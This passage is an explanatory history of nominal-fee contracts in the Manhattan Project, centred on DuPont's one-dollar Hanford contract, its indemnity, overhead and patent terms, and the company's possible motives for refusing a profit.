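# Nominal-Fee Contracts in the Manhattan Project and the Early Atomic Energy Commission Laboratories

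## What is a nominal-fee contract, and why was the fee not simply zero?

Under a nominal-fee contract, a customer, nearly always a government, repays a contractor's costs and adds a fee too small to be a reason for taking the job, such as one dollar. The best-known cases come from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers began taking over the programme from a civilian research office and set up the Manhattan District, led by Leslie Groves, to run it. At Hanford, in Washington State, the chemical company DuPont built and ran three reactors that turned uranium into plutonium, one of the two materials that could fuel a bomb. At Los Alamos, in New Mexico, a laboratory under contract to the University of California designed the weapons. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a short history of the programme,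 Groves hired DuPont for one dollar over its actual costs. The university took no profit either.

After Japan surrendered, the Army kept the plants while Congress argued over who should control atomic energy. The Office of the Chief of Military History (1985) calls this interval a "postwar trusteeship". In January 1947 a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the sites and continued the Army's practice of hiring companies and universities to run them. Some of the AEC's contractors also worked for a nominal fee.

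### Why the Army hired companies and universities

Hanford was a government-owned, contractor-operated plant: the government owned the land, the reactors and the plutonium, and a company ran the plant under contract. Before the war the armed services had mostly either run their own factories, as the Navy did with its powder works at Indian Head in Maryland, or bought from firms that owned theirs. When the defence programme began in the summer of 1940, officials assumed that private capital could finance the new munitions plants, as the War Production Board's *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities* (1944) records. A plutonium works was a poor candidate for private financing because it had one possible customer, nobody had ever run the process at scale, and the plant might be worthless when the war ended. The law already allowed another arrangement, since Congress had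 authorised the Secretary of War to provide for the operation of military plants, with or without advertising for bids (U.S. Congress, 1940).

The government could pay for a reactor and own it, but getting one built was harder, because the government did not employ the people who could do it. The physicists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, who did the research behind Hanford's reactors, had no experience of industrial construction, and the Army had almost no physicists. In its own history of its personnel, the Manhattan District describes getting scientists, professional staff and supervisors through contracts with leading universities and companies, or on release from their employers, when every war programme was short of labour.

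A contract also gave the government a working organisation. Tennessee Eastman, which ran a plant at the project's Oak Ridge site, brought a complete wage and salary schedule that other firms there adopted. The District generally let contractors keep their customary pay policies, within wartime wage controls. It sometimes paid scientists more than its officers thought justified, because the project could not succeed without them. A government department hiring the same people directly would have had to fit them into civil-service grades.

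### Who bears the cost, and who gains from it

The ordinary peacetime contract was fixed-price, or lump-sum. The Naval Historical Center's *Building the Navy's Bases in World War II* describes how it worked and why it failed in an emergency. Officials drew up complete plans, advertised for bids and accepted the lowest one from a competent contractor. The contractor then had to deliver the finished building at that price, keeping any profit and bearing any loss. Prudent bidders raised their prices to cover possible problems, so the government paid for misfortunes that often never happened. Reckless bidders won jobs by leaving out that allowance, and sometimes went bankrupt halfway through.

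The Navy estimated that the surveys, drawings and bidding for its first Pacific air bases would have taken at least a year, instead of the three or four months it actually spent. A fixed price was hardly conceivable at Hanford, because when DuPont accepted the job in December 1942, weeks after the first controlled chain reaction, it had not yet settled how to cool the reactors.

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government takes the risk instead. It repays the contractor's allowable costs, whatever they turn out to be, and normally adds a fee, which is the source of the contractor's profit. In the First World War, this fee was often a percentage of the costs, so a contractor earned more by spending more. Bokel and Clark's *Acquisition in World War II* lists the abolition of this cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost contract among the reforms that followed that war. Congress barred it again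 in the 1940 act but let the Secretary of War use the cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, in which the fee is agreed in advance and does not grow with the costs.

The ban raised some odd cases. Johnsen (1943), in *United States v. Muschany*, had to consider land purchases for a munitions plant in Missouri. The owners had named their price and added five per cent to it for the government's own agent, who therefore earned more when the government paid more. (The Supreme Court upheld the purchases in 1945.)

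Suppose the parties expect a plant to cost $100 million and it costs $120 million. A contractor that bid a fixed price of $105 million loses $15 million. Under a contract that pays cost plus five per cent, the contractor's fee rises from $5 million to $6 million, which rewards the overrun. Under a fixed-fee contract based on the same estimate, the fee stays at $5 million and the government pays $125 million in all. Under a nominal-fee contract, the government pays $120 million plus a fee of one dollar, which is the same whether the job goes well or badly.

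A nominal fee differs from a nominal price. A firm that spends millions on a product and sells it for one dollar bears the cost itself. At Hanford, DuPont gave up its profit, but the government paid for the plant.

Wartime construction came to rely heavily on the fixed-fee contract. The Navy's construction bureau signed 458 of them, worth $4.2 billion, and 5,594 lump-sum contracts, worth $1.2 billion. Under a fixed-fee contract, work could start before the drawings were finished, and the contractor had no reason to dispute changes because the government would reimburse their cost. Bokel and Clark note that this freedom came with closer government auditing and management of the contractor.

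The Naval Historical Center observed that lump-sum contractors working at a loss or on a thin margin tended to cut corners, while fixed-fee contractors readily followed the Navy's instructions on materials and workmanship. If that is right, much of any care found at Hanford could have come from the reimbursement of costs rather than from the lack of profit, and DuPont would have had the same reason to spend on quality with an ordinary fee as with a one-dollar fee.

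### Fee, overhead and profit

A contractor's fee usually differs from its profit. Every company has general running costs, such as its head office, executives and accountants, that don't come from any single job. The share of these costs that it charges to a contract is called overhead. If the government reimburses overhead, most of the fee is profit; otherwise the contractor must pay for it out of the fee.

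The Navy repaid no head-office expenses except isolated items that clearly belonged to one job. It also refused to repay interest on operating funds, executives' salaries and supervisors' bonuses. It repaid at most $9,000 a year of any employee's salary, and the contractor covered the rest from its fee. The Manhattan District was less strict. The Under Secretary of War and Groves could approve salaries above $9,000, and sometimes did.

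The strict version was still in use decades later. The company in *Mason & Hanger-Silas Mason Co. v. United States* ran four government-owned plants under fixed-fee contracts in 1967, two for the AEC and two making conventional ammunition for the Army. The government supplied the equipment and repaid every cost except home-office corporate overhead. The AEC paid a single annual fee for managing its two plants, and the Army paid a set fee for each unit of ammunition.

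A contractor working for a one-dollar fee on the Navy's terms would have been certain to lose money, because those terms did not cover its head-office costs. A firm can break even on a one-dollar fee only if the government also repays its overhead, as it did for DuPont. This repayment can even leave a no-profit contractor better off. If the company would have kept the same head office anyway, the government is covering costs that the company would otherwise have had to fund from other work.

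### What DuPont could have charged

The law set a ceiling on fees. *Executive Order 9001* (Roosevelt, 1941) gave the War Department, the Navy Department and the Maritime Commission wide freedom in wartime contracting, but limited the fixed fee on a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract to 7 per cent of the estimated cost, unless Congress had set another limit in the act that supplied the money. For naval construction, Congress had set a maximum of 10 per cent in 1939, then cut it to 6 and later to 4.

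Actual fees were well below the maximum. They averaged 2.84 per cent of estimated cost on the 416 fixed-fee contracts that the Navy's construction bureau signed between August 1939 and September 1943. According to the Naval Historical Center, the rates were low because the government had taken on the construction risks.

Time's *How to Make a Buck* puts the cost of the Hanford works at $350 million, so a fee of one per cent would have been $3.5 million.

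| Basis for the fee | Rate | Fee on $350 million |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont's contract | none | $1 |
| Average on the Navy's fixed-fee contracts, 1939–43 | 2.84% | $9.9 million |
| Later statutory maximum for naval construction | 4% | $14 million |
| General wartime ceiling | 7% | $24.5 million |

These are rough figures. The Navy's average comes from bases and airfields, so it is only a stand-in for what the Army might have paid a chemical company to design, build and run something entirely new. The percentages also apply to the estimated cost, not the final cost, and an early estimate for Hanford could have been far off.

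That second problem may be smaller than it looks, because officials usually adjusted the fee when they enlarged the job. One Navy contract for Pacific bases began in 1940 with an estimate of about $31 million and ended in 1943 at more than $340 million, close to the size of Hanford. The contractors received additional fees for the added work. At the average rate, the eight of them would have shared nearly $10 million. A fair guess is that DuPont gave up about $10 million, before tax and any overhead it would have had to pay from an ordinary fee.

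Congress has kept both wartime rules. The U.S. Code's *Cost contracts* section for civilian agencies bans percentage-of-cost contracts and generally caps a fixed fee at 10 per cent of estimated cost. For experimental, developmental or research work for the armed forces, the Code sets the cap at 15 per cent. Neither Roosevelt's order nor the present sections set a minimum, so a one-dollar fee broke no rule about fees, and on the face of it a zero fee would not have broken one either.

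### Why a dollar and not nothing

In the passage of his memoir that Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* reproduces, Groves wrote that the contract provided for a dollar "for purely legal reasons". He did not say which law he meant, but there are two obvious candidates.

One explanation for the token fee is the doctrine of consideration. In American law, a promise is generally enforceable only if the other party gives or promises something in exchange, which is called consideration. Courts do not usually ask whether the exchange was fair, so drafters have long written a token dollar into agreements that might otherwise look like gifts. Roosevelt's order partly fits this explanation. He allowed the departments to amend contracts "with or without consideration", but he did not expressly allow them to omit consideration from the original contract.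 A careful government lawyer could conclude that a new contract still needed consideration.

The DuPont contract would probably have been valid without the dollar, though. DuPont promised to design, build and run a plant, and the government promised to repay its costs and bear its losses. On the ordinary view, each promise is consideration for the other, with or without a fee. Paying a dollar was a very cheap way to rule out the weak argument that a company that only gets its own money back has received nothing for its work.

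The other possible reason for the dollar is an 1884 law in which Congress forbade federal officers to accept "voluntary service" except in emergencies threatening life or property. Congress wanted to stop departments from letting people work unpaid and then ask Congress for money it would feel morally bound to pay. But the Attorney General had advised in 1913 that "voluntary" in this law did not mean "unpaid", so building a reactor for no fee would not by itself make a company a volunteer. The law covered people who worked with no agreement and might send a bill later, not someone who had agreed beforehand, in a formal document, to serve for nothing. DuPont had a long written contract, and the government was repaying its costs, so this law gives even less reason for the dollar than the doctrine of consideration does.

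The Manhattan District's other contracts also suggest that a fee was not strictly required. The District sorted them into four types: fixed-fee construction, fixed-fee industrial work, lump-sum or unit-price jobs, and "cost-plus-overhead" research contracts, most of them with universities and colleges. As the name implies, the research contracts paid costs and overhead, with no separate fee. If the law had required a fee in every contract, these would have violated it too, unless paying overhead met the requirement.

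The most likely explanation is legal caution, with convenience as a secondary reason. A one-dollar fee made DuPont's agreement a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, a form that Congress had expressly allowed and that government accountants knew how to handle. This is an inference, since Groves did not explain the choice, but it is consistent with how the auditors later treated the dollar. By his account, the government paid DuPont the whole dollar soon after Japan's surrender, before the expected term of the contract had run out. The auditors disallowed part of the payment, and DuPont had to return thirty-three cents. They treated the dollar like any other fee, as something a contractor earns over the life of the contract. Time reports instead that the government paid only in 1950, because the contract had taken so long to terminate.

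Individuals had a similar arrangement. In both world wars, business executives joined the war agencies in Washington for a salary of one dollar a year, and newspapers called them dollar-a-year men. The token salary made them government employees and avoided any question of unpaid volunteers, but it did not remove their private interests. Many of them kept drawing their usual salaries from their companies, and a Senate committee under Harry Truman complained in 1942 that such men could hardly be expected to forget who was paying them.

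## What did DuPont and the government agree to at Hanford?

DuPont started working on the plutonium project before anyone had told it about plutonium. In August and September 1942 the Army asked the company to lend chemical engineers to the University of Chicago, and described the work only as very important to the war. On 3 October DuPont agreed to help design a pilot plant for the same project without knowing what the plant was for. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, a joint statement by the government, DuPont and the university, records this history. They wrote it in September 1943, shortly before the final contract.

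### From the first approach to a signed contract

Groves wanted DuPont to take on much more than a pilot plant. In June 1942 the Army had chosen an engineering firm, Stone and Webster, to build the whole project. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official 1945 account, the work had become too scattered and complicated for any single company by October. Some people at the Metallurgical Laboratory thought they could manage without a company. In a memoir passage that Isegoria reproduces, Groves recalled them telling him they would design and build the plutonium plant themselves with fifty to a hundred junior engineers and draftsmen. He thought this was absurd, and pointed out that the construction force later reached forty-five thousand.

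On 31 October Groves asked DuPont's officials to take on the full job. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, a short official history, he told them that no other company could do it and that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer. DuPont wanted to see the research first. Its engineers spent three days in Chicago according to the memorandum, or a week according to the Department of Energy, and reported "obvious grave difficulties but no apparent fatal obstacles".

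Groves and Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory, went to DuPont's headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware, on 10 November. The executives told them that regular production might be possible in 1945 if every favourable assumption held, but that the odds were poor. But they did not withdraw, which Groves took as a good sign.

DuPont had also learned that the government was paying for research on two other ways of making material for a bomb, and it suggested comparing all three before committing to plutonium. According to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*, Groves appointed a review committee on 18 November under Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three of its members were DuPont employees. According to the memorandum, the review resulted from DuPont's suggestion, while *The Manhattan Project* treats the three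 appointments as one of Groves's ways of drawing the company in; both accounts may be right. DuPont's staff thus helped judge whether the plutonium project was worth pursuing, at a time when the company would probably have welcomed a reason to refuse.

Groves issued a letter of intent on 1 December, the day before the Chicago physicists achieved the first controlled chain reaction. During the negotiations, Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, said that the company wanted no fee and no patent rights. Groves wrote in his memoir, excerpted by Isegoria, that DuPont immediately accepted a new letter of intent with those terms. This suggests that an earlier version had allowed an ordinary fee.

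The process was slower in the memorandum's account. After the Lewis committee reported in December, the government asked DuPont again, DuPont repeated that it was reluctant and had no experience in the field, and the government insisted. In remarks quoted by the Nuclear Museum, Crawford Greenewalt, who led DuPont's dealings with the Chicago scientists, later recalled that the President's assurance had made the decision a matter of patriotic duty. DuPont signed a letter contract on 21 December.

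A letter contract is a short preliminary agreement that lets a contractor start work and recover its costs while the two sides settle the details. DuPont worked under this one for about nine months. In January 1943 it began organising staff and signed a supplement for the pilot plant at Oak Ridge. The parties signed the full, or "definitive", contract that autumn, at about the time construction of the first Hanford reactor began.

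The drafters of the definitive contract left out or coded the product, the site, the production units, the process and the raw materials, according to the Hagley archive's guide to the company's papers, *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*. On 6 November 1943, Kenneth Nichols of the Manhattan District sent DuPont a "Top Secret Letter" that defined the missing terms. The parties then changed the contract through thirteen supplements and eleven change orders. DuPont's company secretary kept some of the most sensitive papers in a vault, including one memorandum on the technical basis of the contract and another on the negotiations.

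### What DuPont promised to do

DuPont promised to "attempt" to design, build and run the plant. In the memorandum, DuPont and the government wrote that nobody could be sure the company would succeed, particularly in the time allowed. The plant was supposed to make about a pound of plutonium a day. By September 1943, scientists had made about four-millionths of a pound, using laboratory methods that could not be scaled up.

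The parties also agreed to define the job as building three reactors of 250,000 kilowatts each, however much plutonium they produced, because the expected output was a guess. The original plan was for four reactors that would together make about 600 grams of plutonium a day, and the estimate fell to 450 grams when the Army cut the number to three. DuPont called its cost figures rough estimates too, because it had made them before finishing its designs or even its study of the process.

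These terms protected DuPont from a breach-of-contract claim if the reactors failed. They also helped the government, because DuPont had not promised any output that could be put at risk when the engineers changed the cooling from helium to water.

According to the Department of Energy, DuPont insisted from the start on complete control of the work, and Groves and Compton liked the idea because having one company in charge would spare them much of the trouble of coordinating university researchers with industry. But DuPont depended on the University of Chicago for nuclear physics, and the memorandum's signatories agreed that the university would review every major technical decision and concur before the company acted on it. The university did not guarantee that the process would work or be safe.

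### Costs, overhead and salaries

The fixed fee was one dollar because of DuPont's own history. The government avoided paying a larger fee but covered all other costs of the work.

The government repaid some of DuPont's costs directly and, as Smyth describes, paid allowances for the company's overhead. DuPont calculated Hanford's share of the overhead using its normal accounting practices, and independent public accountants audited the result. When the work ended, the company had to return any allowances it had not spent.

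This last rule mattered more than the size of the fee. An allowance is paid before the exact costs are known, so a contractor that receives $3 million for overhead and spends $2.5 million makes $500,000, even if its fee is zero. By returning the difference, DuPont gave up this second source of profit.

The company also kept its own pay scales for the people it moved to the project or hired for it. DuPont had learned from lending engineers to Chicago in the summer of 1942, when they went onto university salaries and the university could not match their company benefits. Corporate salaries were then roughly one and a half to two and a half times what government technicians and engineers, or university faculty, earned for equivalent work. An engineer who would have cost the government $4,000 a year as its own employee could therefore cost $6,000 to $10,000 at Hanford.

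For that money the government got DuPont's experienced managers, who might otherwise have stayed away. Much of the company was already doing war work, so an engineer could serve the war effort without moving to a desert in Washington State. DuPont's management thought it wrong to ask long-serving employees to give up their rank, pay and benefits to become civil servants, possibly for years. The company also benefited in practice, because its staff kept their seniority and could return to their old careers when the project ended.

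DuPont's shareholders went without a profit on Hanford, but the company's engineers and managers drew their usual salaries at the government's expense.

### Patents, plutonium and waste

The government received all patent rights from the project. Without this term, DuPont could have worked for a dollar and still gained a commanding position in a new industry, because patents on reactors or plutonium chemistry might have been worth far more than any fee the Army could lawfully have paid. Groves recalled that Carpenter wanted to be certain the company would receive no patent rights, so the clause suited both sides. It gave the government control of the inventions and made DuPont's claim to be working without profit much easier to believe.

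Whatever the contract's terms, DuPont kept the knowledge its engineers had gained. It left Hanford with more experience of building and running large reactors than any other firm in the country, which is one reason the Atomic Energy Commission chose it in 1950 for the Savannah River plant.

The government also owned everything that went into or came out of the reactors. It supplied the uranium, and DuPont only had to turn the metal into finished fuel. DuPont would deliver the plutonium at the site, in a composition the parties would agree on later, and the government was fully responsible for it once delivered. The company expressed no opinion on whether plutonium would work in a weapon.

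Government ownership of the waste may have been worth more to DuPont than anyone could calculate at the time. The liquid left after plutonium extraction was corrosive, hot and highly radioactive. The memorandum projected that a year of full operation would require 25 million gallons of storage for an indefinite period, because operators could not put the liquid into the river or the ground. The liquid still contained valuable uranium, but nobody had a process for recovering it, and developing one would have taken effort away from producing plutonium.

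Hagley reports that Hanford produced plutonium until 1988, and that estimates put the clean-up at more than thirty years. Later operators produced most of the waste, but a company that owned even the wartime share would have been tied to the site long after its contract ended.

### Who would pay for a disaster

The most valuable term for DuPont was probably the indemnity, under which the government agreed to bear the company's losses and liabilities. A serious accident was a real possibility. According to the memorandum, if cooling water stopped for a few seconds and the safety devices failed, the water in the reactor could be expected to begin boiling within three seconds. An explosion or fire could then spread radioactive smoke over a wide area, killing or injuring people and forcing everyone else to leave.

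A company would normally buy insurance against accidents, but Groves gave two reasons why DuPont could not. One was secrecy, because an insurer that takes on a very large risk passes parts of it to other insurers (reinsurance), and each of them needs to know what it is covering. Groves could have told one representative about the project, but not all of those insurers.

The other reason was that insurers could not have set a price even if Groves had told them everything. Nobody knew what the hazards were, how likely they were, how much damage a major accident would cause, or when the effects would appear and how long they would last. Groves was thinking of the workers who painted luminous watch dials during the First World War, whose radiation injuries took years to appear. A Hanford worker might likewise fall ill long after DuPont had left.

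Hagley's guide lists a Travelers insurance policy, with nine endorsements, that applied to both DuPont's Hanford and Oak Ridge contracts. The policy presumably covered ordinary industrial risks and left the government to bear the unusual ones.

The government set up a special fund for claims that did not come from a major catastrophe, according to Isegoria's extracts from the memoir. DuPont controlled the fund so that money would still be available many years later, and an injured worker could be paid without waiting for Congress to vote the money. The government had to approve each claim before payment, so the company could not settle claims generously at public expense on its own. DuPont relied on the government's general promise for a catastrophe, which would have cost far more than the fund could cover.

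DuPont wanted more than an Army officer's word for this promise. At the company's request, Vannevar Bush, head of the government's wartime research office, wrote to Roosevelt explaining why the United States was taking responsibility for the unusual hazards. Roosevelt initialled the letter, and DuPont received a photographic copy. Hagley dates the letter to March 1943, about three months after DuPont signed the letter contract. Roosevelt's initials would have made it much harder for a later administration to argue that Groves had exceeded his authority in a secret agreement, though they added no new promise.

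The September memorandum explains most fully why the parties thought the indemnity fair. DuPont had no experience of radioactivity, had told the government so, and had accepted the work only because the government insisted. Since it was working "for national war effort reasons only", its resources "cannot justly be placed in jeopardy". The company would work as safely as its judgement and the advice it received allowed. But it disclaimed responsibility, without an exception for negligence, for any harm that its judgement or its employees' acts or omissions caused to the project, the workers or anyone else.

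DuPont needed the indemnity because the work was hazardous, though the dollar fee made it easier to justify to auditors and, later, to Congress. It is reasonable to argue that a company that gains nothing from a job should not be ruined by it. But DuPont would almost certainly have asked for the same protection even if it had received the highest fee that Roosevelt's wartime order allowed, about $24.5 million. It still could not have bought insurance, and one bad accident could have cost it many times that amount.

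As a result, no private organisation would have had to pay for an accident. DuPont relied on Chicago's science, Chicago gave no guarantees, and the government had agreed to cover the costs. DuPont still had reason to be careful, because an accident could have damaged its reputation and killed its employees, but it did not risk bankruptcy.

### Speed and safety before cost

The government also agreed, in effect, that DuPont should not save money at the expense of safety. In the memorandum, which the government and the university signed, DuPont recorded its understanding that speed, assured production and safe operation were the "paramount objectives", and that cost was secondary, "though never to be left out of consideration".

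DuPont had written support for expensive precautions. If an auditor asked in 1946 why it had bought a second set of pumps, the company could point to the government's instructions. Both parties openly accepted that thick shielding, an isolated site and widely separated buildings would make the plant much more expensive.

They did not rank speed and safety, however, and the two often conflicted. The precautions that raised the cost also delayed design and construction. DuPont had learned in the chemical business to move from the laboratory to a full-sized plant through more and longer stages than the programme allowed. At Hanford it had to design the reactors before it had any operating experience from the pilot plant. According to the memorandum, this was because "the highest Government authorities" considered time critical. DuPont could argue for caution within the programme, but the government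 had already made the largest choice between the two in favour of speed.

A contractor with an ordinary fee could have received the same instructions, so the instructions, like the repayment of costs, may explain any care that DuPont took.

### The right to leave

DuPont could leave the project nine months after the war ended, so its wartime duty would not turn into a permanent business that it had never wanted. This right to leave was a serious weakness for the government, because DuPont employed the people who knew how to run the only large reactors in the world.

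DuPont used the option promptly, asking Groves in September 1945 to find a replacement and promising to stay until 31 October 1946. According to the Department of Energy, Groves called the decision "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint", and Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, appealed to Carpenter to reconsider, but Carpenter politely refused. If the nine months ran from Japan's surrender, they ended in about June 1946, so DuPont seems to have stayed a few months longer than it had to. General Electric then took over the plant.

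DuPont would not lose a fee by leaving, and the Army had none to offer that might have kept it. Patterson could only appeal to the sense of duty that had persuaded the company in 1942, which was no longer enough in peacetime.

### Getting the contract past the auditors

The Comptroller General, an official outside the Army, could have upset the arrangement. He headed the General Accounting Office, whose auditors examined federal spending and could disallow payments they thought improper. The Army had used fixed-fee contracts before, but Groves regarded the terms on cost reimbursement, losses and the right to leave as unique. If auditors had later rejected those terms, DuPont might have had to argue over millions of dollars in overhead and salaries while much of the evidence was still secret.

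Groves persuaded the Comptroller General to accept the contract by arguing that its unusual terms served the government, since they brought in a single large company capable of the work. This approval was important to DuPont because the company's fee was only one dollar. A contractor that expects a profit of $10 million can absorb a disallowed expense of $100,000, but for DuPont almost any disallowed expense would be a loss.

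### When DuPont received its dollar

Groves wrote that DuPont collected its fee soon after Japan's surrender and returned thirty-three cents to the government, but Time reported that the company did not collect it until 1950.

The sum in Groves's story is at least plausible. Japan surrendered about thirty-two months after DuPont signed the letter contract. If the contract had an expected term of four years, DuPont would have earned two thirds of its one-dollar fee by then, or sixty-seven cents. But Groves published his memoir in 1962, while Time published its account within weeks of the payment it described.

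Both accounts could be true if DuPont returned thirty-three cents in the 1940s and received a final payment in 1950. Time would then have mistaken the last instalment for the whole fee. This is a guess that can't be confirmed without a payment record. DuPont received no more than a dollar in either account.

### How much the project cost

The accounts also differ on the project's cost. Time gave the cost of the Hanford plant as $350 million, but historians have also described DuPont's contract as a half-billion-dollar project. The two figures probably measure different things. Time was describing a plant that DuPont had built, while the larger figure may also include the cost of running it until 1946, and perhaps the pilot plant at Oak Ridge, which had its own contract. This explanation can't be confirmed without a breakdown of the half billion.

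Even the larger figure may understate what the government spent on making plutonium. The Army bought the uranium separately, and DuPont's cost records for Hanford and Oak Ridge left out its value. Each of the three reactors needed about 200 tons of uranium.

The estimate of what DuPont gave up depends on the figure used. If the whole half billion had carried the Navy's average fee, DuPont would have given up about $14.2 million rather than $9.9 million. The lower figure is safer for construction, and DuPont might have negotiated a separate fee for running the plant.

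## Why did DuPont refuse a profit?

DuPont refused a profit partly because it remembered how harshly people had criticised it after the First World War, and because it feared losses large enough to wipe out the company. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Walter S. Carpenter’s Interview*, DuPont's wartime president recalls that the refusal "was not entirely unselfish on our part". Carpenter brought up the one-dollar fee himself when the journalist Stephane Groueff asked him in January 1965 how the plutonium job had looked when the Army first described it.

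Carpenter was seventy-seven by then and began by joking that he had trouble remembering what he did yesterday. But executives seldom invent motives that make them look less generous, so his admission probably deserves more weight than a claim that the company acted only from duty.

In late 1942, DuPont agreed to build Hanford but refused to make any profit from it. Some of the suggested motives explain the agreement much better than the refusal.

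### Patriotism

Carpenter gave DuPont's employees the patriotic explanation in a letter of 24 August 1945, less than two weeks after Japan announced its surrender. The company also insisted that official histories record its reluctance. It had already stated that reluctance in the September 1943 memorandum, when the project was still secret and no outsider could have accused the company of wrongdoing.

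DuPont seems to have been genuinely reluctant to take the job. Carpenter told Groueff that it had sounded about as feasible as perpetual motion, and that some of DuPont's senior technical people were unenthusiastic. The company was already building and running many large government plants. Groves told the executives that Germany might be working on the same weapon, and Carpenter said it was "unthinkable" for an American company with DuPont's history to refuse. When Groueff asked whether DuPont had done the work mostly as a patriotic duty, Carpenter agreed.

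The directors do not seem to have treated Hanford as a business opportunity. The nine members of the executive committee, who knew what the project was, made the decision. Carpenter then presented it to the full board of thirty, warned them that the results might be catastrophic, and got their approval without further discussion. Groves later wrote that a report lay face down in front of each director and that nobody turned it over. Carpenter could not remember this and suspected that Groves had exaggerated the scene. He also pointed out that a board of thirty usually approves what its officers recommend, so the lack of questions is only weak evidence of patriotic feeling.

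Patriotism is a good explanation of why DuPont took the job but a poor one of why it refused a profit, because a company can serve its country and still charge an ordinary fee. Other firms on the project did so, and nobody has suggested that they were less loyal.

### The "merchants of death"

DuPont supplied 1.5 billion pounds of gunpowder in the First World War, about 40 per cent of what the Allies used, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. Smedley Butler, a retired Marine general who campaigned against war profits, wrote in his 1935 pamphlet *War Is a Racket* that DuPont's average annual profit rose from about $6 million before the war to $58 million during it.

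DuPont had also quarrelled with the government over a fee. In late 1917 Newton Baker, the Secretary of War, stopped the company's first contract for a giant powder plant because he thought its commission was too high, and the argument delayed the work for months. DuPont then built the plant at Old Hickory, Tennessee. The Department of Energy reports that by the end of World War I the plant could make 900,000 pounds of powder a day and had a town for 30,000 workers.

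These profits became a national scandal in the 1930s. In 1934 a bestselling book called *Merchants of Death* accused arms makers of encouraging wars to sell weapons. The Senate set up a committee under Gerald Nye of North Dakota to investigate the munitions industry, and over the next eighteen months it held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses. Members of the du Pont family had to explain the company's wartime contracts, prices and dividends in public. The committee found little hard evidence that arms makers had conspired to start the war, but people continued to call DuPont a merchant of death.

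Carpenter still resented the accusation thirty years later. He told Groueff that nothing could be sillier, because war disrupts and damages ordinary industry. But he added that DuPont could expect to hear the charge again, even if it was baseless.

The hearings had ended only six years before Groves went to Wilmington. DuPont's executives had learned that a wartime contract could be read out in the Senate many years later, so the secrecy of the Manhattan Project would protect them only temporarily. Profiting from Hanford was also unusually risky, because the company would have taken millions of dollars for a useless plant in the desert if the project failed, or made money from the most destructive weapon ever built if it succeeded. In either case, DuPont could answer critics by pointing to its one-dollar fee.

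The du Pont family had a personal interest in that answer, since it still owned a large part of the company and its name was attached to the scandal. All the shareholders gave up the fee, but the family, as the largest of them, also had the most to gain from a better reputation.

Concern for its reputation explains DuPont's fee better than patriotism does, because it accounts for the refusal of profit itself. But if reputation was the reason, DuPont should also have refused profits on its other weapons work, and it did not.

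### DuPont's other war work

During the Second World War, DuPont built and ran government powder and high-explosives plants under ordinary fixed-fee contracts. These were the products that had brought the company before the Nye Committee, so if it had been determined never to profit from war again, it would have refused a profit on them first.

DuPont did not do all of its atomic work for a dollar. In his August 1945 letter, Carpenter told employees that the company had done other atomic work under more usual agreements. He may have been thinking of its plant at Deepwater, New Jersey, where, according to the Department of Energy, DuPont operated one of the project's three production lines for turning uranium ore into metal. The company could estimate the costs and dangers of this fairly familiar kind of chemical processing far better than those of a reactor.

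DuPont also sold its ordinary products during the war. Carpenter said that the government was taking much of the output of its commercial plants, and the company as a whole earned more than $50 million a year. Its refusal of a profit at Hanford was therefore an exception, and explaining it requires identifying what was different about Hanford.

The atomic plant differed from DuPont's powder work in several ways. It was extraordinarily expensive, nobody knew whether it would work, its product was a new kind of weapon, and an accident could have destroyed the company. Fear for its reputation can explain DuPont's choice only in combination with these differences. The company seems to have accepted that it could defend an ordinary fee for making powder, which the Army had bought by the pound for generations. A fee of several million dollars would have been much harder to defend for an experiment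 whose whole cost and risk fell on the public.

### Contractors on the same project who took fees

The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, K-25, is the most useful comparison because the Army arranged it at almost the same time. K-25 separated the rare, fissionable form of uranium by pumping a corrosive gas through thousands of porous metal barriers. On 14 December 1942, a week before DuPont signed its letter contract for Hanford, the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg accepted a letter contract to plan and design K-25. According to the Manhattan District, Kellogg then set up a wholly owned subsidiary, the Kellex Corporation, to keep the work separate for security and accounting reasons.

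Kellex's position was like DuPont's in many ways. It had to design an enormous plant around a process that nobody had tried on an industrial scale, and the most important part, the barrier, did not yet exist in usable form. The government did not require Kellex to guarantee success. The parties postponed the financial terms until April 1944, when they agreed on a cost-plus contract that paid Kellogg $2.5 million.

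K-25 cost roughly half a billion dollars, so this fee was about half of one per cent of the plant's cost. But Kellex did only part of what DuPont did at Hanford. It designed K-25 and supervised the work, while J. A. Jones and Ford, Bacon and Davis were the main builders. A Union Carbide subsidiary operated the plant for a separate fixed fee.

Tennessee Eastman, part of the photographic company Eastman Kodak, ran another Oak Ridge plant, Y-12, which cost nearly as much as K-25. Y-12 separated uranium with large magnets arranged in ovals called racetracks. The Army paid the company $22,500 a month, plus $7,500 a month for each of the first seven racetracks and $4,000 for each one after that. With nine racetracks running, the fee came to $83,000 a month, or almost $1 million a year.

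| Contractor | Job | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Design, build and run Hanford | $1 |
| Kellex | Design K-25 and supervise its construction | $2.5 million |
| Tennessee Eastman | Run Y-12 | About $1 million a year with nine racetracks |

These firms took fees for urgent, secret and uncertain work on the same weapon, so the Army clearly did not expect its contractors to forgo them. Secrecy, patriotism and the risk of failure can't by themselves explain why DuPont did.

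Kellogg built refineries and chemical plants, and Eastman Kodak was famous for cameras and film. Unlike DuPont, neither company had become a public symbol of war profits, which fits the reputational explanation well.

But DuPont and Kellogg also differed in their finances and in the dangers of their work. Kellogg was an engineering firm that depended on fees, so a contract that occupied its best people for three years without profit would have hurt it badly. DuPont made most of its money from products and could afford to give up one fee. Hanford's reactors also posed a different order of danger. K-25's designers had to keep too much fissionable uranium from collecting in one place, but a reactor was meant to run a chain reaction continuously. With so few contractors to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of DuPont's reputation from the effects of its wealth and its fear of an accident.

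### What the refusal cost

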